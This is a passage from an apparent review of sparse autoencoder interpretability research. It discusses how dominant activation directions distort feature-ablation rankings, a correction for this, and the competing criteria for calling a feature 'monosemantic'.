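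Three results support this explanation. Removing only the part of each top feature that lay outside the dominant direction reproduced 88 to 100% of the damage in the four models Delisle and Tan checked. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most damaging features had no close match in an autoencoder trained from another random start, compared with 19 to 27 of a random 50. A penalty on total activation, which is lower for the single-feature solution (10 against 12.5 in the example), raised the share of matched top features in GPT-2 from 6.4% to 94.9%.

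The correction is to remove the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and add it back to the output afterwards. In the five affected models, labels for the most damaging features then scored about as well as labels for ordinary features, or somewhat worse. The features also became more useful for changing the models' behaviour. Delisle and Tan tried to make a model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed, while ignoring changes to other nouns. Using five of the top features, they never succeeded in Pythia-1.4B before the correction, but succeeded 37.5% of the time after it. The success rates with corrected features were only 7.1% in GPT-2 and 2.0% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

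Llama is an exception, because its most damaging features had good label scores before the correction and worse ones after it. Its massive activations occur mainly at the marker that opens a text, and the features that rebuild them fire almost nowhere else. A label such as "the start of the text" would be easy to write and would predict their firing very well, which may explain the good scores before the correction. But such a label would not describe the content the model is processing.

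The result also depends on how a researcher removes the feature. Setting a feature to zero removes its whole contribution, while replacing its value with another of its usual nonzero values is gentler. When Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's features by the gentler method, 83% of the top 50 had a match in another autoencoder even without the correction, compared with only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B. A large ablation effect is therefore evidence that the model's output depends on the feature in its current autoencoder, but not that the model itself has a corresponding part.

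### What "monosemantic" should mean

Researchers usually hope that a unit with one meaning will also have one that people can understand. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a post on the Alignment Forum, identifies this as an assumption behind much work on sparse autoencoders. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) argues that the word "monosemantic" has become too vague because researchers apply five different criteria to it:

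1. The unit fires on a coherent set of inputs.
2. It reliably detects a particular concept.
3. A short description in ordinary language fits its behaviour.
4. It plays a single causal role in the model's computation.
5. Nobody can split it into smaller components.

A unit can meet some of these criteria and fail others, so the paper distinguishes three roles a criterion can play. It can be evidence, but not proof, that a unit is monosemantic. It can describe a property that is desirable because it makes the unit intelligible to people. Or it can be part of the definition of monosemanticity. Only two conditions, close to items 4 and 5, belong to the definition. The unit must correspond to a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail.

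On this view, a unit can be monosemantic without being legible to humans, though legibility is still desirable. Short descriptions seem to be a matter of legibility, while coherent firing and reliable detection fit more naturally as evidence that a unit is monosemantic.

The separation works well on several known cases. The pair of dense features that Sun and colleagues linked to the model's uncertainty about the next token seems to have a single role, but nobody could have guessed that role from the contexts in which the features fire. A feature can also be easy to describe and have several meanings. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) points out that a feature with five unrelated triggers can get a high label score if the label lists all five, so label scores alone don't show that a feature has one meaning.

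The causal condition is hard to apply because ablation can make a unit look more or less important than it is. Many of the features that Delisle and Tan found most damaging to remove are just one arbitrary way of rebuilding a dominant direction. A large ablation effect is therefore not enough, and the condition must also require that the feature match a variable in the model, which is much harder to establish. Conversely, removing a unit that the model normally uses may change very little if the same information exists elsewhere.

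The condition about splitting depends on the level of detail. In Bricken and colleagues' small autoencoder, one feature fired on all base64 text, while a larger autoencoder had three narrower features. A single feature may be enough to explain how the model recognises base64, but splitting letters from digits clearly helps to explain which character the model predicts next. The same feature is then monosemantic for one purpose and not for another. This is defensible only if researchers state the level of detail before they examine the feature, because otherwise they could defend almost any broad unit by choosing a coarse enough level.

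A harder case is the one-neuron network that Bricken and colleagues used to explain polysemanticity. Its neuron fires on two unrelated features, A and B, and the network has no other information, so it makes the same prediction for both. Knowing that the input was either A or B is enough to explain that prediction, and distinguishing between them adds nothing. By the two conditions, the neuron could therefore count as monosemantic, although nearly everyone would call it polysemantic. It would count as polysemantic if the explanation also had to cover what makes it fire. The definition therefore needs to specify whether an explanation covers a unit's inputs, its effects or both, the same distinction that separates the two kinds of label.

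How often the structural and human senses coincide is partly an empirical question. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) acknowledges that a structurally well-defined unit may make distinctions that don't match human categories. It compared the stability of autoencoder features with the consistency of their meanings across 40 combinations of dataset, model and autoencoder, and found a rank correlation of 0.71. More stable features therefore tended to have more consistent meanings, but a correlation of this size allows many exceptions.
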